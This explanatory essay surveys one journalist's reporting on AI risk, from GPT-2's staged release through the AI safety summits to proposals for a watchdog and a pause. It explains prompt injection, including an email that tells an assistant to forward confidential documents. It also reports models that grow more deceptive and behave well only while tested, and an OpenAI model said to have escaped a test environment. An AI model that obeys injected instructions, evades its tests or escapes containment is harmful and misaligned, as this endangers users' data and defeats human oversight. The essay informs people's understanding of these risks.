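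### GPT-2, the text generator OpenAI held back

GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages to continue whatever text a user gave it. When the Guardian tried it, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI's 'deepfakes for text', GPT2, may be too dangerous to be released*, the system wrote a plausible continuation of the first line of "Nineteen Eighty-Four" and invented quotes from politicians to continue a news story. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam, fake reviews and false news. Jack Clark, its policy director, said the company needed to experiment first, because many outsiders would be better than its staff at thinking of malicious uses.

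The headline on Hern's report ended with the words "say creators", which was fair because the Guardian's test showed only that the prose was convincing. The claim that it could do harm was OpenAI's opinion, and few outsiders could examine the full model to check. Anima Anandkumar, who ran machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the idea of a gradual release in MIT Technology Review but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Clark replied that anyone who hopes to build AGI will need precedents for handling risky research, and that somebody has to create them if none exist.

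OpenAI did release the model, in stages. According to CSET, a think-tank at Georgetown University, a small version came out with the original announcement, a medium one in May, a large one in August and the full one in November. By then, outsiders had started to copy it. One of them, Connor Leahy, said on Twitter that he would publish his replica in defiance of the company, but he later changed his mind. Another group published a replica built with about $50,000 of computing.

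In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It admitted that it could not see every threat and that determined people could replicate a model without waiting for its release. It also expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. The alarm was premature for GPT-2, and the nine-month delay probably prevented very little, but the forecast about better models was sensible. People still cite GPT-2 as evidence that AI companies exaggerate or that they once took more care.

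### Hinton's warning

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Hern interviewed him for the Guardian that week. According to The Decoder's (2023) summary of the interview, Hinton had suddenly become aware that something really bad could happen. He offered no remedy, but wanted people to think hard about whether they could do anything. He was not optimistic because, as he has often repeated, he knows of hardly any case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one.

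Hinton also discussed his politics in the interview. Bernie Sanders, Musk and the White House had all asked for his advice, and he expected to disagree with at least the White House. In remarks that Fortune reprinted, he said that the Defence Department surely considers itself the only safe owner of such technology, yet it is the only body ever to have used nuclear weapons. He called himself a socialist who opposed private ownership of "the means of computation", but he thought Google had behaved as responsibly as anyone could expect of a company under capitalism. His warning is harder to dismiss as marketing because he had given up his job and was arguing against private ownership of the industry he helped to create.

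Later that month Hinton's name appeared at the top of a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI. Fortune (2023) described it as a call for urgent regulation, but the statement doesn't mention regulation, which is probably one reason so many people with different interests could sign it. By October Hinton's most immediate worry was unemployment, and military uses of AI were a longer-term one.

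His argument about intelligence and control is suggestive but not conclusive. In nature, less intelligent animals rarely control more intelligent ones, but no animal has ever designed a cleverer rival, chosen what that rival learned from, or tested it before releasing it. The comparison would be more worrying if AI systems started to design their successors, because people would then lose some of those advantages.

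### Bletchley and Seoul

Six months after the interview, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including America and China, and the European Union had agreed on a shared understanding of the risks and on the need to work together. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, called the declaration a solid start. That seems right, since it required nothing of its signatories, but getting both America and China to sign a document about catastrophic risk was an achievement. Britain also used the summit to launch the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

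Hern's colleagues wrote the Guardian's main reports from Bletchley. *AI Safety Summit 2023* credits Kiran Stacey and Dan Milmo with both the news story on the declaration and the round-up of what delegates said about keeping control of AI. Those articles don't show what Hern thought of the summit.

The next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, turned Bletchley's broad agreement into more definite promises. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, which relied on the Guardian's coverage, describes several declarations by governments and companies. Sixteen AI companies promised, among other safety commitments, to explain how they would recognise intolerable risks and to hold back a model if they could not reduce those risks. The commitments were voluntary, and each company could decide which risks were intolerable.

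Attendance was also much lower than at Bletchley, which Semafor took as a sign of fading interest in safety. The hosts had added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* says the complaint that this diluted the original purpose has some merit. By the third big summit, in Paris in February 2025, the consensus had broken down. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said there that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that this was "very difficult for the world to do".

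### Why AI systems may never be secure

Hern's work at The Economist has covered a more ordinary danger that already exists. In September 2025 the paper published an unsigned article on why AI systems might never be secure. Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote that he had talked to Hern for it (Willison, 2025). Willison was one of several people to coin the term "prompt injection", in the summer of 2022, for the weakness the article describes.

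Most software keeps commands separate from data, so a sentence typed into a spreadsheet cell won't be run as a command. But a language model receives both its owner's request and the web page it has to summarise as text. If the page contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and this usually works, but nobody has found a way to make it work every time.

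The danger is greatest when a system can see private information, read text written by strangers, and send messages to the outside world, a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that manages someone's email can do all three. A stranger could email it an instruction to forward confidential documents, and the owner might never notice.

Early cases caused more embarrassment than financial loss. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off a customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear at them on command. Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, and feared that the industry would not take the problem seriously until somebody did. Meanwhile, companies were releasing powerful new tools with all three conditions built in.

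Willison called the article the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication. He has acknowledged that he may be biased because it quotes him, but he is also well placed to notice mistakes. Hern deserves part of the praise because he did at least some of the reporting, while the gloomy headline is The Economist's.

Within a week The Economist published a second article, on how to stop the lethal trifecta, which Willison liked "a lot less". He doesn't say who wrote it, so his objections apply to the paper rather than to Hern. The article recommended that AI engineers learn to think like the Victorians, who couldn't trust their iron and so built bridges stronger than they needed to be. Willison agreed about software in general but not about security, where he considers 99% a failing grade.

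The arithmetic supports his view. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 500 times is almost certain to. Unlike bad iron in a bridge, an attacker can search for the weakest point by trying one wording after another. Willison would remove one of the three conditions, usually the ability to send information out. This is safer, but an email assistant that can't send email is much less useful, so companies keep hoping that extra layers of protection will be enough.

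### Is a catastrophe close?

The Babbage episode of March 2026 with the heads of AISI was about much larger harms. The notes to The Economist's *AI catastrophe could be around the corner* begin with a dispute between the American government and Anthropic, and suggest that AI developers are putting speed before safety. They warn that AI could help malicious people cause destruction, and that the models themselves are becoming more capable of deceit.

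These dangers need different defences. A laboratory can try to stop a model from helping a terrorist by refusing certain requests and watching for suspicious customers. Deceit undermines the tests, because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well until the test ends. AISI's staff are useful sources on both dangers because they have no models of their own to sell. But a body set up to look for dangerous abilities will find more of them than one that looks for ordinary uses, and a model that shows a dangerous ability in a test is still some way from causing a disaster.

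Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that AI's current threat to computer security amounted to "warning shots", and that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could pose the same threat, along with graver biological and nuclear ones. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, which is the best reason to act before a catastrophe instead of waiting for proof that one is coming.

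The best reason to doubt these dangers is that causing mass death takes more than knowledge. A would-be poisoner also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and luck, and the police and public-health services have AI too. AI companies can also misjudge how people will use their products, as happened with GPT-2. Doubt is harder to justify for hacking, which needs little besides a computer.

The episode's title is a warning that a catastrophe "could" be close, and its notes raise the question of whether one is imminent. The notes link to unsigned Economist articles with a similar message. They contain no answer attributed to Hern, so the alarm in them is best read as The Economist's.

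### Hassabis's plan for a watchdog

Hern interviewed Hassabis about regulation in 2026. The subject also came up in an episode of The Economist's Babbage about an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment and attacked another AI company. Hern appeared in that episode with Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

Hassabis had spent months preparing a proposal. In June 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted regulation fast enough to keep up with them. The following month he published a manifesto, which he explained in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He modelled the proposed watchdog on FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by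 the industry and answers to a government regulator.

Laboratories would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing, up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to be sold in America, whether it was open or closed and whichever country it came from. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on the board. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

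The plan partly solves the problem that Hassabis described in Paris. It can start before most of the world agrees, because a Chinese or French company that wants American customers would have to take the test. Events had also made Washington more receptive. In June the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Even a company that dislikes regulation might prefer a known test to a sudden freeze and improvised negotiations.

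It has weaknesses too. A rule about the American market cannot stop a criminal from downloading an open model that a foreign company has published elsewhere, the danger Hassabis says is 18 months away. Testing models before release does little about accidents inside a laboratory. And a watchdog that relies on industry funding may hesitate to offend the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would be more independent but might struggle to hire people who could earn far more at the companies it inspects.

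### Could rivals agree to pause?

Pausing AI development is a bigger demand than testing each model for a month. On 16 September 2026 Hern appeared on The Economist's podcast The Intelligence, in *The end of the world is AI?*, an episode about whether a pause was "possible or feasible". The topics included human extinction, Altman and Amodei. The other two guests covered culture and South Asia, so Hern almost certainly answered the question about a pause.

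Two AI laboratories may each believe that both would be safer if they slowed down. But if only one slows down, it loses customers and influence over the technology, and the world is hardly any safer. Each therefore keeps going and can sincerely blame the other. America and China face the same problem, with military power at stake instead of customers.

A pause could still work if each side could check on the other. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide and depends on chips that few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips and monitor their use. Inspections would be less effective if researchers found ways to make much better models with the same computing power, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they track chips. The length of the pause also matters. A government might accept six months but refuse the international agreement that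 one group of researchers has drafted, which could postpone superintelligence for decades.

America and China have shown some interest in cooperating. At the end of April 2026 Sanders, whom Hinton had offered to advise three years earlier, held a discussion on Capitol Hill that included two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* summarised their message as "no country can manage the risks alone". It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering putting AI on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. A deal doesn't require trust, since America and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. But both sides would have to fear losing the race less than continuing it, and the summits since Bletchley give little sign that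 they do.

The Economist's own answer was pessimistic. The programme's notes link to an unsigned article from the previous day, whose web title states that making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be. Hern's segment covered the same subject, and he may well share this view, but the notes don't include his conclusion.

### Should anyone believe the bosses?

Hassabis, Amodei and Altman warn about a technology they are racing to build. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think such talk is hype. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast, they mocked Bernie Sanders for his "descent into doomerism" after he hosted a panel with Max Tegmark on the existential threat of AI.

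Their side has a good case. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful, which investors like to hear. Nobody can test a claim about a machine that doesn't exist yet, so the people making such a claim should bear the burden of proof. Strict rules may suit large companies that can afford to comply, and Hassabis's rules would also apply to the cheap open models that compete with Google's. Most seriously, talk of extinction can distract politicians from current harms, such as the secret recordings and badly paid work that Hern exposed at the Guardian.

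Amodei accepts a little of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the loudest, borrowed their language from religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians were more excited by AI's opportunities than worried about its risks. But he argues that the danger doesn't depend on political fashion.

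Hype also can't explain every warning about AI. Hinton left his employer before he gave his interview, and AISI's staff work for a government. Nor does a commercial motive make a statement false. Drug companies profit from their medicines, so regulators require trials instead of guessing whether the companies are sincere. Claims about what an AI model can do today are likewise credible when outsiders have tested them, but forecasts of extinction need more caution, whoever makes them.

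Hern's method at the Guardian was similar. He attributed the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous to the people who had built it, and the paper tried the system for itself. That distance is harder to keep in his present job, because he depends on company bosses for interviews. A listener on *The ultimate AI explainer* admired him for being "in close touch with the people developing the frontier models", which is both an advantage and a risk for a reporter. Hern has not said whether he thinks the bosses are, in general, sincere in any of this work. Published criticism of his reporting on AI's dangers is hard to find, and the most pointed objection to The Economist's coverage remains Willison's complaint about the Victorian bridges.
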